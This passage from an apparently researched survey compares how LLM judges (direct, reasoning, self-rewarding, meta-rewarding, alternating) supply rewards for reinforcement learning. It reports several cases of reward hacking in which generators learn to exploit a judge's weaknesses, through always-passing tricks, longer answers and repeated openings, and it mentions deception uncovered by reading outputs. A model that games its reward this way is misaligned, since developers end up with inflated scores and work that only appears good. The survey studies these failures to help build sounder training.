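| 8B, reasoning, distilled from long reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The direct judge with rubrics agreed with the reference judge more than any other, yet its generators still learned to exploit it. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed in agreement by less than one point but had opposite effects on their generators. The difference came from distillation, which required training a judge on long examples of the reference judge's written reasoning. Even with this training, a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge only reduced the decline. An untrained 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge brought little improvement, although the rewards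 it gave rose quickly.

Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that supervising the judge's reasoning is more valuable than supervising its verdicts alone. But their results could also arise because a judge that copies the reference judge's reasoning copies its weaknesses too, so that the same tricks work on both. In that case, the judges in the last two rows of the table lead a generator to those weaknesses. The direct judges' failure was at least visible, because the reference judge's scores fell.

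### Judges for stories

Raychev and colleagues compared judges on creative writing. Their reference judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on Reddit votes, answered directly. They trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using GRPO for those that reasoned and supervised training for those that answered directly. They then used each judge to train a generator with online DPO for about 460 steps. Every ten steps, they saved a set of stories for the reference judge to rate in Elo points. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons.

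On the fixed test, reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. In the loop, direct judges gave the higher peak rating in seven of eight settings:

| Generator | Judge | Direct judge's lead in peak rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
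| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Direct judges lead by 126 points on average, and five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. The intervals cover only uncertainty in the stored comparisons. Each row compares only two training runs, one with each kind of judge, so repeating either run could change the result. Using each run's peak also favours lucky snapshots, but averaging each run's five best snapshots still puts direct judges ahead in seven settings, by 107 points on average.

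Generators trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, by an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for the other generators. In one run, the generator and the reasoning judge had 4 billion parameters each. Between steps 320 and 460, the generator's rating from the training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 501. The two scales are separate, so only the directions of change can be compared. At step 460, the reference judge rated this generator below one trained with an untrained reasoning judge, by 501 to 542. Single snapshots are noisy, though, and ten steps earlier this generator had been ahead by 577 to 414.

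A less accurate version of a judge can train a better generator. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points during its training and used each version to train a generator. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better generator than the later version with 82.3%. This single, smaller experiment doesn't establish that judges should stop training early, but it is a reason to keep several checkpoints and try more than one.

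Using a larger judge helped even when the judge was already larger than the generator. With direct judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, a 4-billion-parameter generator reached peak ratings of 1,488, 1,549 and 1,719. (These ratings come from a larger pool of runs and are not comparable with those in the previous example.) The trend was less regular for reasoning judges: the 8-billion-parameter judge led to a peak of 1,507 and the 14-billion-parameter judge to 1,451. A line fitted through all 16 runs gives a gain of about 136 points for each doubling of a direct judge's size and 176 for each doubling of the generator's. The generator's size therefore mattered slightly more, but a larger generator also needs more compute to run after training, while a larger judge adds compute only during training.

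Larger generators may also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner. Under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest generators peaked near the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter generator peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter generator at about step 130. Raychev and colleagues suggest exploitation as a possible cause but did not test it.

All these ratings depend on one reference judge, so Raychev and colleagues ran a small check with another model, Qwen3-235B. They took the highest-rated snapshots from two settings and had Qwen3-235B compare 40 pairs of stories from each. Stories from generators trained with direct judges won 17 of 40 comparisons in one setting and 25 of 40 in the other. The total, 42 of 80, is 52.5%, with an interval from 41.7% to 63.1%, so the check doesn't show which kind of judge is better. But it casts doubt on the size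 of the direct judges' lead, because the reference judge's ratings imply that their stories should win about 68% of comparisons in the first setting and 82% in the second, or about 60 of the 80.

A highly rated generator could also be repetitive. When the generator and judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's best generator had the same opening line. The judge compares only two stories at a time, both written for the same prompt, so it can't detect that a good opening is repeated across prompts.

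### Why the two studies disagree

| | Liu, Yu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reference judge | gpt-oss-120b, reasons first | Qwen3-32B trained on votes, answers directly |
| Training of reasoning judges | Distillation from the reference judge, then GRPO | GRPO only |
| Verdicts | Mostly scores from 0 to 9 | Choices between two stories |
| Training of generators | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |
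| Domain | General requests | Creative writing |
| Judges whose generators got higher ratings | Reasoning judges | Direct judges, in 7 of 8 settings |

Distillation probably explains part of the disagreement. Without it, the reasoning judges in the first study failed too, and those in the second study couldn't learn from the reference judge's reasoning because it wrote none. The two studies therefore agree that a reasoning judge trained only on verdicts can do well on a fixed test but give disappointing results when used to train a generator.

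A broader explanation is that each reference judge favored generators trained by judges similar to itself. In both studies, the most successful judges reached their verdicts the same way as the reference judge, through long reasoning in one and directly in the other. Raychev and colleagues raise a related possibility, that their direct judges and their reference judge share preferences inherited from the original Qwen3 models. This way of reconciling the two studies is an inference that neither tested. One test would be to have each study's reference judge rate the other study's generators.

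Direct judges led to severe reward hacking in the first study but only a mild decline in the second. Pairwise verdicts can't fully explain this difference, because Liu, Yu and colleagues also tried a direct pairwise judge and its generator failed. The shorter training, the update rule or the narrower domain may have mattered. Neither reference judge is human, so neither study can show which kind of judge produces a generator that people would prefer.

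### Which mistakes do the most damage

Two judges with the same accuracy can train very different generators, because accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Raychev and colleagues show this for DPO, in which the weight of a correct verdict falls to 0.12 when the implied rewards of the two stories are 2 apart. A wrong verdict on such a pair has a weight of 0.88, so it cancels about seven correct ones on similar pairs. Mistakes also add up if they all favour the same feature, such as a familiar opening line, whereas scattered mistakes pull the generator in different directions and partly cancel.

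With pass-or-fail verdicts, the important distinction is between passing a bad output (a false positive) and failing a good one. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Themis*, give the formula for precision, the share of passes that are deserved:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\rho}{p\rho + (1-p)\alpha}$$

Here $p$ is the share of outputs that are good, $\rho$ is the share of good outputs that pass, and $\alpha$ is the share of bad outputs that pass. Suppose a judge passes every good output ($\rho = 1$) and only 6% of bad ones ($\alpha = 0.06$). On a test where half the outputs are good, its precision, the share of passed outputs that are good, is 94%. But if only 1% of the generator's outputs are good, precision is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.06), or about 14%, so about six out of seven rewards go to bad outputs. Tests usually contain about as many good outputs as bad ones, while a generator that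 is just starting on a hard task produces mostly bad ones.

GRPO makes these false positives harmful. In a group of eight bad outputs, a perfect judge fails all of them and the generator doesn't change. A judge with a 6% false-positive rate passes at least one of them in 39% of such groups. If it passes exactly one, that output gets an advantage of +2.65 and the rest get −0.38. By contrast, if one output in eight is good and the judge misses it, all the rewards are zero and the generator only misses a chance to learn. On easy tasks, missed successes do more harm. If all eight outputs are good and the judge fails one, that output gets an advantage of −2.65. A developer should therefore worry most about false positives early in training and on hard tasks, and about missed successes later.

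Li, Wu and colleagues built their judge on this principle. It evaluates recordings of agents that operate phones and computers, and its reviewer component searches each recording for failures that the other components missed. On a balanced set of 1,409 recordings, the reviewer raised precision from 85.7% to 92.8% but lowered recall, the share of successes recognised, from 88.4% to 82.3%. These figures imply that the false-positive rate fell from about 15% to 6%. For an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, the reviewer would raise precision from about 40% to 59%.

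They did not train agents with and without the reviewer, but a comparison with an earlier judge, ZeroGUI, points the same way. On phone recordings, ZeroGUI with a 235-billion-parameter model had a precision of 79.3% and a recall of 89.8%. OS-Themis with an 8-billion-parameter model had a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 78.6%. Both judges then trained agents to use Android phones, with built-in rules checking the results:

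| Judge used for training | Accuracy on phone recordings (%) | Success of 4B agent (%) | Success of 8B agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.3 | 47.6 |
| ZeroGUI, 235B | 82.5 | 46.1 | 51.7 |
| OS-Themis, 8B | 85.6 | 50.9 | 53.4 |
| OS-Themis, 235B | 92.3 | 51.3 | 54.7 |

The small judge with few false positives trained better agents than the large judge that missed fewer successes. The two judging methods also differ in other ways, so precision may not be the only cause. Replacing the small OS-Themis model with the large one raised the judge's accuracy by almost seven points but raised the agents' success rates by only 0.4 and 1.3 points.

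The average false-positive rate can also hide a kind of bad output that the judge always passes. In the simplified analysis by Li, Wu and colleagues, every bad output has the same chance of passing, and training moves in the right direction whenever good outputs pass more often than bad ones. In practice, some bad outputs are more likely to pass than others. Suppose 4% of bad outputs use a trick that always works and the other 96% pass only 2% of the time. The average is about 6%, but training will reward the trick as much as a good answer. If the trick is also easier, the generator will probably learn it first.

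Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, found that a judge that was nearly perfect on a test could fail completely as a source of rewards. They trained customer-service agents that lost reward for breaking rules. The judge, a copy of the agent's own model, caught every violation, and only 6% of its accusations were false, each punishing a correct action. Agents trained with this judge completed no tasks and still broke a rule about 0.94 times per episode. Agents trained with an exact rule that applied the same penalties averaged 0.38 violations per episode and a success rate of 0.33.

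Li and Shi blame the false accusations, since a frozen copy of the judge failed in the same way as one that changed with the agent. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the success rate with the exact rule had a standard deviation of 0.47 over three runs, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would give.

The second experiment used airline customer service, where the hard part is understanding what the customer wants. The agent's model predicted which episodes had failed much better than fixed rules did, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.63 against 0.23. But it was a much worse source of rewards. Average training reward went from 0.01 to zero with the model as judge, from 0.10 to 0.35 with the rules, and from 0.09 to 0.50 when the agent was rewarded only for the final outcome. Such a judge can still help find failures that a person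 should look at.

### How capable the judge has to be

If the judge is no better at a task than the generator, it may not recognise the generator's mistakes, and training it may not help. Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, in *RLLM*, tested this on mathematics. They sampled solutions from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 generator, had gpt-oss-120b mark them as correct or incorrect, and used GRPO to train judges of two sizes on these labels. Each judge then trained the same generator, and they measured the results on five mathematics competitions with known answers:

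| Judge | Judge's accuracy (%) | Generator's average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.2 |
| 1.7B, before training | 56.6 | 38.8 |
| 1.7B, after training | 56.9 | 37.8 |
| 32B, before training | 70.3 | 41.9 |
| 32B, after training | 81.1 | 43.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, no further training | – | 41.3 |

Training raised the large judge's accuracy by 11 points but added almost nothing to the small judge's. Only the large judge produced a better generator after training than before, by a modest 1.5 points. The trained large judge also did better than gpt-oss-120b, the much larger model that had labelled its training data, so size alone doesn't determine a judge's value.

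The small judge was right only slightly more than half the time, yet it raised the generator's score by 3.6 points. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model that led a public ranking of reward models, raised it by only 0.8. A judge as weak as the generator can still be useful, but training that judge on the generator's outputs doesn't give it an ability it lacks.

The judge's training data also mattered. Whitehouse and colleagues trained two more 32-billion-parameter judges in the same way, one on solutions from a weaker Llama model and the other on those from a stronger 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Both became more accurate on solutions like those they had trained on, but neither improvement carried over to the generator. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), which includes this work, likewise reports that training the judge on the generator's outputs improves results.

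This may help explain the results of the two larger studies. Raychev and colleagues trained and tested their judges on stories written by people, and Liu, Yu and colleagues used answers from a pool of other models. Neither test contained the outputs the judge would later score. A test on samples from the generator would have been closer to the task, at least early in training.

### Trying out candidate judges

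Better test scores sometimes lead to better results in use. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Less, Evolve More*, trained judges to predict whether a proposed change to a machine learning program would improve it, make no difference or make it worse. The labels came from running the programs. The judge with 9 billion parameters was right 60.7% of the time and the one with 35 billion 63.3%, compared with 46.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the number of runs fixed, the final programs averaged 41.5 points when the smaller trained judge chose which ideas to run, 41.4 with the larger one, 39.9 with Gemini and 38.8 without a judge.

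The advantage also held in training a generator of ideas. The judge supplied the reward when it was confident, and the program ran the experiment when it wasn't, which allowed 2.75 times as many updates for the same number of experiments. The conditions were favourable, because the labels recorded real outcomes and the judges had learned from ideas by the same model whose ideas they later selected. Even so, the trained judge that was more accurate on the test did no better in use than the other trained judge.

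A fixed test can therefore eliminate weak judges, but it ranks strong ones poorly. It is more informative if it uses outputs from the current generator, in their natural proportions of good and bad, and if the developer counts false positives separately. To choose among the remaining judges, the developer needs to train a generator on each one's rewards and compare the resulting generators.

Short trials can mislead, however. Liu, Yu and colleagues' large direct judges looked good until reward hacking appeared, and the sharp rise under their reasoning judges began only after 700 steps or more. A trial should therefore last about as long as the planned run. Few developers can run trials that long for more than two or three judges, since one of the 1,200-step runs with a reasoning judge occupied 64 processors for about 120 hours. The standard used to compare the resulting generators matters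 just as much. Rules or known answers are best where they exist. Elsewhere, people need to read a sample of the outputs, because reading them exposed the deception in the study with the most impressive scores.

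## One model as both generator and judge

A developer can use the generator as the judge by giving it a different prompt. The same weights then produce and score the outputs, so training on those scores changes how the model judges as well as how it writes. Training it to judge better also changes its later outputs. The judge therefore changes at every training step unless the developer keeps an older copy for judging, whereas a separate judge changes only when the developer updates it.

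Published systems differ in whether and how they train the model to judge. The simplest use rewards to train only the model's outputs, so its judging gets better or worse as a side effect. Others also train the model on its judgements, rewarding each one for matching human labels or for being consistent with the rest. Meta-Rewarding, a 2024 method, adds a third role in which the same model compares its own judgements and selects the better ones for training.

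### Judging as a side effect

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on two sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. One set had 3,200 requests with good human-written answers, and the other had 1,630 examples of judging. People had ranked the answers in the collection but hadn't explained their rankings, so the researchers had a fine-tuned version of the model write explanations and scores, and kept those whose scores agreed with the human ranking.

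The judging prompt awards up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Before any training on judging, the model matched the human order on 65.1% of pairs with this prompt, but on only 26.6% with a prompt that described the scores as five levels of quality. The second figure is so far below 50% that many answers probably received tied scores.

Each round of training then had five steps:

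1. A fixed chat model wrote new requests in the style of the human ones.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each request.
3. The same model judged each answer three times, and the program averaged the scores.
4. The program paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and dropped ties.
5. DPO trained the model on the pairs.

The first round used 3,964 pairs. The updated model then wrote and judged the answers for the second round, which used 6,942.

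| | After fine-tuning | After one DPO round | After two DPO rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 (%) | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| Agreement with human rankings (% of pairs) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Mathematics, code and reasoning score (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| Score on other subjects (out of 10) | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
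| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers, and language-model judges tend to favour longer ones. In blind comparisons on 50 requests, the researchers also preferred the later versions, so at least some of the improvement was visible to people. Training on preferred answers alone didn't help, so the rejected ones were needed too.

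The model's judging improved even though neither DPO round included judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging is one more instruction to follow, so a model that follows instructions better also judges better. The two rounds raised agreement with people by only 3.0 percentage points, though, whereas earlier training on 1,630 judging examples had raised it by 13.6. The test covered only about 190 requests, so chance could account for part of the 3.0-point gain.

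Accuracy on GSM8K fell in both rounds, and the win rate on mathematical and logical requests didn't improve. Yuan and colleagues think that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and that their starting data contained too little reasoning. Judging errors may also have contributed, because a model that can't solve a problem has trouble telling which of its four solutions is right. Many of its preference pairs may therefore have ranked the wrong answer higher.

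### A third role to check the judge

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argued that if a model is trained to write better but not to judge better, progress levels off or the generator starts to exploit the judge. They therefore added a *meta-judge*, the same model under a third prompt, which compares two judgements of one answer and picks the more accurate one.

Training started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, fine-tuned on the judging examples from the earlier work. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 requests and judged every answer 11 times. The average scores determined the pairs of answers for DPO. To correct for length, each pair combined the shortest of the top answers, as the preferred one, with the longest of the bottom answers, as the rejected one. A setting controlled how much of the score range counted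 as top or bottom. If scores ran from 3.8 to 4.8 and the setting was 0.4, any answer above 4.4 counted as top and any below 4.2 as bottom.

To build the pairs of judgements, the program chose the answer whose 11 scores varied most, because the judge was least certain about it. The meta-judge compared every two of the 11 judgements in both orders, up to 110 comparisons per request. If the judgement shown first won 60% of the time overall, each win by the judgement shown first counted 0.4 and each win by the one shown second counted 0.6. The program turned the results into Elo ratings and paired the highest-rated judgement with the lowest-rated one.

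Only the first two rounds trained the judging. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after a correction for length, compared with a version that never trained the judge:

| Round | Answers only (%) | Answers and judgements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.93 | 27.85 |
| 2 | 30.38 | 32.66 |
| 3 | 34.87 | 35.45 |
| 4 | 35.49 | 39.44 |

The final gap of four points is the main evidence for the meta-judge, but it is hard to interpret because the gap was only 0.6 points after the third round, and the two versions used different length settings in the fourth. On Arena-Hard, the final scores were 29.1 and 27.3, each with a margin of error of about two points.

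The model's judging barely improved. After four rounds, it agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of 170 pairs of answers, compared with 56.0% for the original chat model and 53.0% for the version without judge training. The difference between the two trained versions is about eight pairs. In another test, each model picked its own best and worst answers and GPT-4 checked the choice. The two trained versions scored 64.5% and 64.4%.

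Wu and colleagues also found why the judge training stopped working. The meta-judge chose the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time at first, and 98% of the time after one round. The judge learned from these choices to score more generously. Its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. Nothing corrected this drift, because the loop had no outside labels to mark generous judgements as wrong.

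### Keeping outside labels for the judge

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, train both roles in a single GRPO run but use known rankings to teach the judging. Each batch mixes three kinds of input:

| Input | What the model writes | What supplies the reward |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematics or coding problem | Eight solutions | A rule that checks each solution |
| A request with answers in a known order of quality | Eight judgements, each scoring all the answers | Agreement with the known order |
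| An open-ended request | Eight answers | The model's own scores |

Agreement with the known order is Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order:

$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{sign}\big[(s_i - s_j)(g_i - g_j)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $s_i$ is the score the model gives answer $i$, and $g_i$ is its place in the known order, with larger numbers for better answers. Suppose the right order is A, B, C and the model scores them 8, 5 and 6. It correctly ranks A above B and A above C, but wrongly ranks C above B, so the reward is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

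For an open-ended request, the model reads its eight answers in one prompt and writes eight scores, which GRPO uses directly as rewards. The model gets no reward for the scoring itself, so it isn't rewarded for judging its own answers generously. The first 100 steps leave out open-ended requests so that the model can learn to judge before its scores are used as rewards.

Lu and colleagues compared this with ordinary GRPO under a separate, fixed judge. All the models started from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. The last column gives accuracy on RewardBench, a test of judging, for whichever model did the judging:

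| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Mathematics average | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 24.7 | 57.2 |
| GRPO with a separate scalar judge | 36.4 | 32.1 | 79.7 |
| GRPO with a separate generative judge | 42.2 | 32.7 | 83.6 |
| URPO, equal mix of all three inputs | 44.8 | 35.7 | – |
| URPO without open-ended requests | 31.4 | 35.0 | 85.2 |
| URPO without checkable problems | 43.1 | 28.6 | 84.7 |
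| URPO without known rankings | – | – | 62.4 |

Without known rankings, the model judged only slightly better than before training, even though it had practised on checkable problems and scored its own answers throughout. Lu and colleagues conclude that a base model can't learn to judge from its own rewards alone. Checkable problems also helped, since the model trained on both rankings and problems judged better than the separate judge, which had trained only on rankings.

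Two features of the results weaken the case for a model that rewards itself. The abstract reports 44.84 on AlpacaEval and 85.15 on RewardBench, but these scores come from different models, and the one that scored 85.15 on RewardBench generated poor answers. The model that never scored its own answers already averaged 35.0 in mathematics, well above the 32.7 reached with a separate judge. Most of the mathematical gain therefore seems to come from training in judging, which the generators in the ordinary GRPO runs didn't get. A fairer comparison would also train the generator on the rankings but leave the scoring to a separate judge.

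The benefit also varied with the starting model. With Qwen3-8B, URPO scored 39.3 on AlpacaEval, against 36.8 for training with a separate generative judge, but the two methods were level in mathematics. Training collapsed with the standard Llama 3.1 base model, so Lu and colleagues switched to a version with extra training on reasoning.

### Rewarding the judge for consistency

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses no outside labels. For each request, the model writes four answers and compares all six pairs four times each, with the order reversed half the time. These 24 verdicts supply the rewards for both roles. An answer's reward is based on its win rate. A verdict earns 1 if the answer it picked has the higher overall win rate of the two, −1 if it has the lower one, and 0 if they are equal. GRPO then trains the model on the answers and verdicts together.

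This is less crude than rewarding agreement with the majority on each pair. Suppose answer A loses to answer B in three of their four comparisons but wins all eight against C and D, while B wins only four of its eight against them. A then has nine wins and B has seven, so the three verdicts for B each get a reward of −1 and the single verdict for A gets 1. The other comparisons can outweigh the majority on a pair, but they can't correct a bias that affects all of them, such as a preference for long answers. To control for length, Ou and colleagues count only comparisons in which the lengths differ by less than about 20%, and give more credit when the shorter answer wins. Without this rule, summaries grew from about 600 tokens to more than 1,000 within a few steps.

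They trained Qwen3-8B and measured its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 52.4 |
| Self-Rewarding | 51.3 |
| Online DPO with the model's own verdicts | 54.1 |
| Meta-Rewarding | 54.7 |
| SERL | 59.9 |
| SERL without the reward for verdicts | 54.5 |
| SERL without the reward for answers | 51.5 |
| SERL without reversing the order | 54.0 |

Training the judge for consistency added 5.4 points. This is better evidence for judge training than the Meta-Rewarding comparison because the rest of the method stayed the same. Training only the judge made the answers slightly worse than before. SERL's lead over the two older methods is less informative because Ou and colleagues removed the human judging examples from both to make the comparison fair.

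The average reward for verdicts rose from 0.45 to 0.6. Ignoring ties, the share of verdicts in line with the overall ranking therefore rose from about 73% to 80%. Ou and colleagues describe the result as 80% accuracy in consistency, but it measures only how well the judge agrees with itself, which could improve even if the judge became more biased.

### DeepSeek-V4's judge

DeepSeek-V4 is the largest known system in which one model is both generator and judge. For tasks that rules can't check, DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models. Instead, it wrote rubrics for the training requests and had the generator score its own outputs against them. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train the model in both roles, so that its reasoning ability would carry over to its verdicts.

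DeepSeek states that using one model as both generator and judge gives very robust scores and better results with only a small, varied set of human annotations. Its description of the method includes no figures to support either claim. It doesn't give the judge's accuracy, the number of annotations or the formula for the judge's reward, and it doesn't compare the shared model with a separate judge. The finished model's benchmark results don't show how much the sharing contributes either, because DeepSeek also changed the architecture, the training data and the way it merged specialists. DeepSeek-V4 does show that a developer can use a shared judge in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

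### The case for sharing weights

Skills can transfer between generating and judging. In URPO, training on checkable problems improved the model's judging, and training on judging probably improved its mathematics. Using one model for both roles also saves memory and computing, because the developer runs one model instead of two.

*Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training time is saved when the generator judges its own answers. The tests used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. A conversation has 11 criteria on average, and the judge checks each one separately, so four answers need about 44 verdicts. With a separate judge, scoring took 70–80% of each training step's time. Letting the generator do the scoring cut the time per step by up to 30% on the same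 number of processors.

A third argument is that a shared judge keeps pace with the generator, while a fixed judge falls behind. Ye, Yue and colleagues tested this almost directly, since they trained Qwen3-32B once with a frozen copy of itself as the judge and then with its current weights. GPT-4.1 graded the results on the 1,000 hardest conversations:

| Judge during training | Score |
|---|---|
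| No training | 0.147 |
| Frozen Qwen3-32B | 0.446 |
| Current model | 0.486 |
| Current model, with more random sampling of verdicts | 0.500 |

The current model was the better judge to train with, but perhaps not because it had become more accurate. In the run with the frozen judge, the generator's agreement with physicians rose only from 0.670 to 0.675. Still, training on answers alone didn't make the model a worse judge. The physicians' rubrics probably helped, because the model only had to decide whether an answer met a criterion, not what a good answer should contain.

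In *AudioRSI*, Fan, Ren and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage in questions about sound recordings. Their generator earns one reward for a correct answer and another for how often its reasoning beats that of the other responses in its group in pairwise comparisons. A copy of the generator makes these comparisons. The program updates the copy every 200 steps, unless the generator's accuracy has dropped below the copy's. The copy stays fixed between updates because a judge that changed at every step could rate the same reasoning differently each time.

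Accuracy on unfamiliar questions levelled off with a frozen outside judge but kept rising with the refreshed copy. Refreshing too rarely lost most of the benefit, which suggests that keeping the judge up to date mattered, not just the choice of model. The total gain was modest. The model scored 76.1% on one benchmark and 62.5% on another, compared with 74.6% and 62.1% for the same model trained on the same data with a reward for correct answers only.

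### Errors that both roles share

The main objection is that a model can't correct a mistake it doesn't detect. Suppose a model has learned the wrong date for an event and gives it in six of eight answers. As a judge it relies on the same date, so it passes those six and fails the two correct ones. GRPO then makes the wrong date more probable, which reinforces the error in both roles. A judge built from a different model might have learned the right date. A frozen copy of the generator would repeat the error, but training wouldn't reinforce it in the judge.

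The results above fit this objection. Self-Rewarding brought little improvement in mathematics, where the judge has to identify correct answers. The meta-judge reinforced its bias toward high scores. Before training, Qwen3-32B scored its own medical answers at 0.288, while GPT-4.1 scored them at 0.147, although a third model, Kimi-K2, scored them nearly as high, at 0.250. Li and Shi's customer-service agents failed when a copy of their own model made false accusations.

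A model that shares weights between generator and judge can still use outside information, and the more convincing systems all do. URPO uses known rankings, AudioRSI uses correct answers, and Ye, Yue and colleagues use physicians' rubrics. In the medical experiments, adding 1,000 verdicts from GPT-4.1 to the training data helped an 8-billion-parameter model but not the 32-billion-parameter one, so a weaker model may need more outside help judging. SERL is the hardest case for the objection to explain, because it improved the answers without any outside labels. However, those answers were scored by other language models, which may share some of its preferences.

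A model can also fail to use knowledge it has when it judges. Sun and colleagues' judges, for example, gave wrong verdicts on some questions they could solve themselves. Training can correct such mistakes without adding new knowledge, and this may be why sharing weights works as well as it does.

### What the theory guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer mathematical guarantees for a model that trains on its own rewards. Their model doesn't write verdicts. The reward for an output is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it:

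$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

With this reward and a KL penalty that compares each round with the one before, the best possible update raises every probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Take $\beta = 1$, which squares the probabilities, and three possible answers:

| Answer | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
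| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Training makes the model more certain of whichever answer it already preferred. If it preferred A and A is correct, it will give the right answer more reliably. But if B is correct, the same training leaves the model almost never giving the right answer.

The main theorem limits how often the model remains unsure after $T$ rounds:

$$P\big[\pi_T(y_T^\star \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \lesssim \frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}\right)$$

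Here $y_T^\star$ is the final model's own most likely output, $1-\delta$ is the confidence required, and $n$ is the number of examples per round. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its top output for any input in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between the log probabilities of its top two outputs. The quantity $\kappa_0$ is the average of 1 divided by the probability of the starting model's top output. The term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so an unsure starting model does little lasting harm. But Fu and colleagues prove that a single round can fail badly, with a worst-case failure rate at least of the order of $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$.

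The formula doesn't refer to a correct answer or a person's preference. The theorem guarantees only confidence, so a model that is certain of a wrong answer satisfies it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds make the model consistent with itself and don't fit it to an outside preference. They describe the later rounds as efficient learning, but the quantity they bound is still the model's confidence in its own top output.

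The bound is also too loose for long outputs. If the most likely answer has 200 tokens, each with a probability of at most 0.9, then the probability of the whole answer, and therefore $c$, is at most $0.9^{200}$, or about $7 \times 10^{-10}$. With 5,000 examples per round, the first term alone comes to about $530/(\gamma\delta)$, ignoring constants and logarithms. A probability can't exceed 1 anyway, so an upper bound above 1 adds no information, and the theorem is informative only for short answers or enormous datasets.

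The guarantees don't apply to the systems with written verdicts either. The reward that Fu and colleagues analyse always gives a less likely answer a lower score, but a judge that writes its verdict can give an unlikely answer a high score, for example when it finds a mistake in the usual answer.

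## Separate generator and judge trained in turn

A fixed judge can become less useful as the generator improves. The generator's outputs may all come to meet the judge's criteria equally well, so their rewards no longer differ, or they may become unlike anything the judge was trained to assess. Alternating training therefore updates the judge too. The generator trains on the verdicts of a fixed judge, then the judge trains on the newest outputs of the now fixed generator, and the cycle repeats. Each has a stable target because only one changes at a time.

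The difficulty is rewarding the judge, because nobody has labelled the outputs the generator has just written. Published systems differ mainly in how they deal with this problem. Most also train only part of the judge. Some divide the judge into a *rubric writer*, which writes criteria for a request, and a *scorer*, which applies them to an output. Others train a *critic*, which points out a fault in an output.

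### Labels from the generator's own history

*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trains a rubric writer without outside labels. The rubric writer and the generator are both Qwen3-8B and share weights by default, and a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model scores the outputs. In the generator's phase, the rubric writer produces one rubric per request, the scorer rates eight outputs against it from 0 to 1, and GRPO updates the generator. After 50 steps, the rubric writer's phase begins.

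This phase needs pairs of outputs in which one is probably better. The program can make them in three ways:

- **Temporal contrast** pairs a new output with one from 20 to 100 steps earlier and counts the new one as better.
- **Inferred question** has the generator read an output, guess what request it answers, and then answer the guess. The second answer counts as worse because it may miss part of the original request.
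- **Rubric-conditioned** pairs contain one output that the generator wrote with a rubric in its prompt and one that it wrote without. The first counts as better.

The rubric writer's reward depends on how far apart its rubric places the two outputs:

$$r = 0.7\,(s^+ - s^-) + 0.3\,f$$

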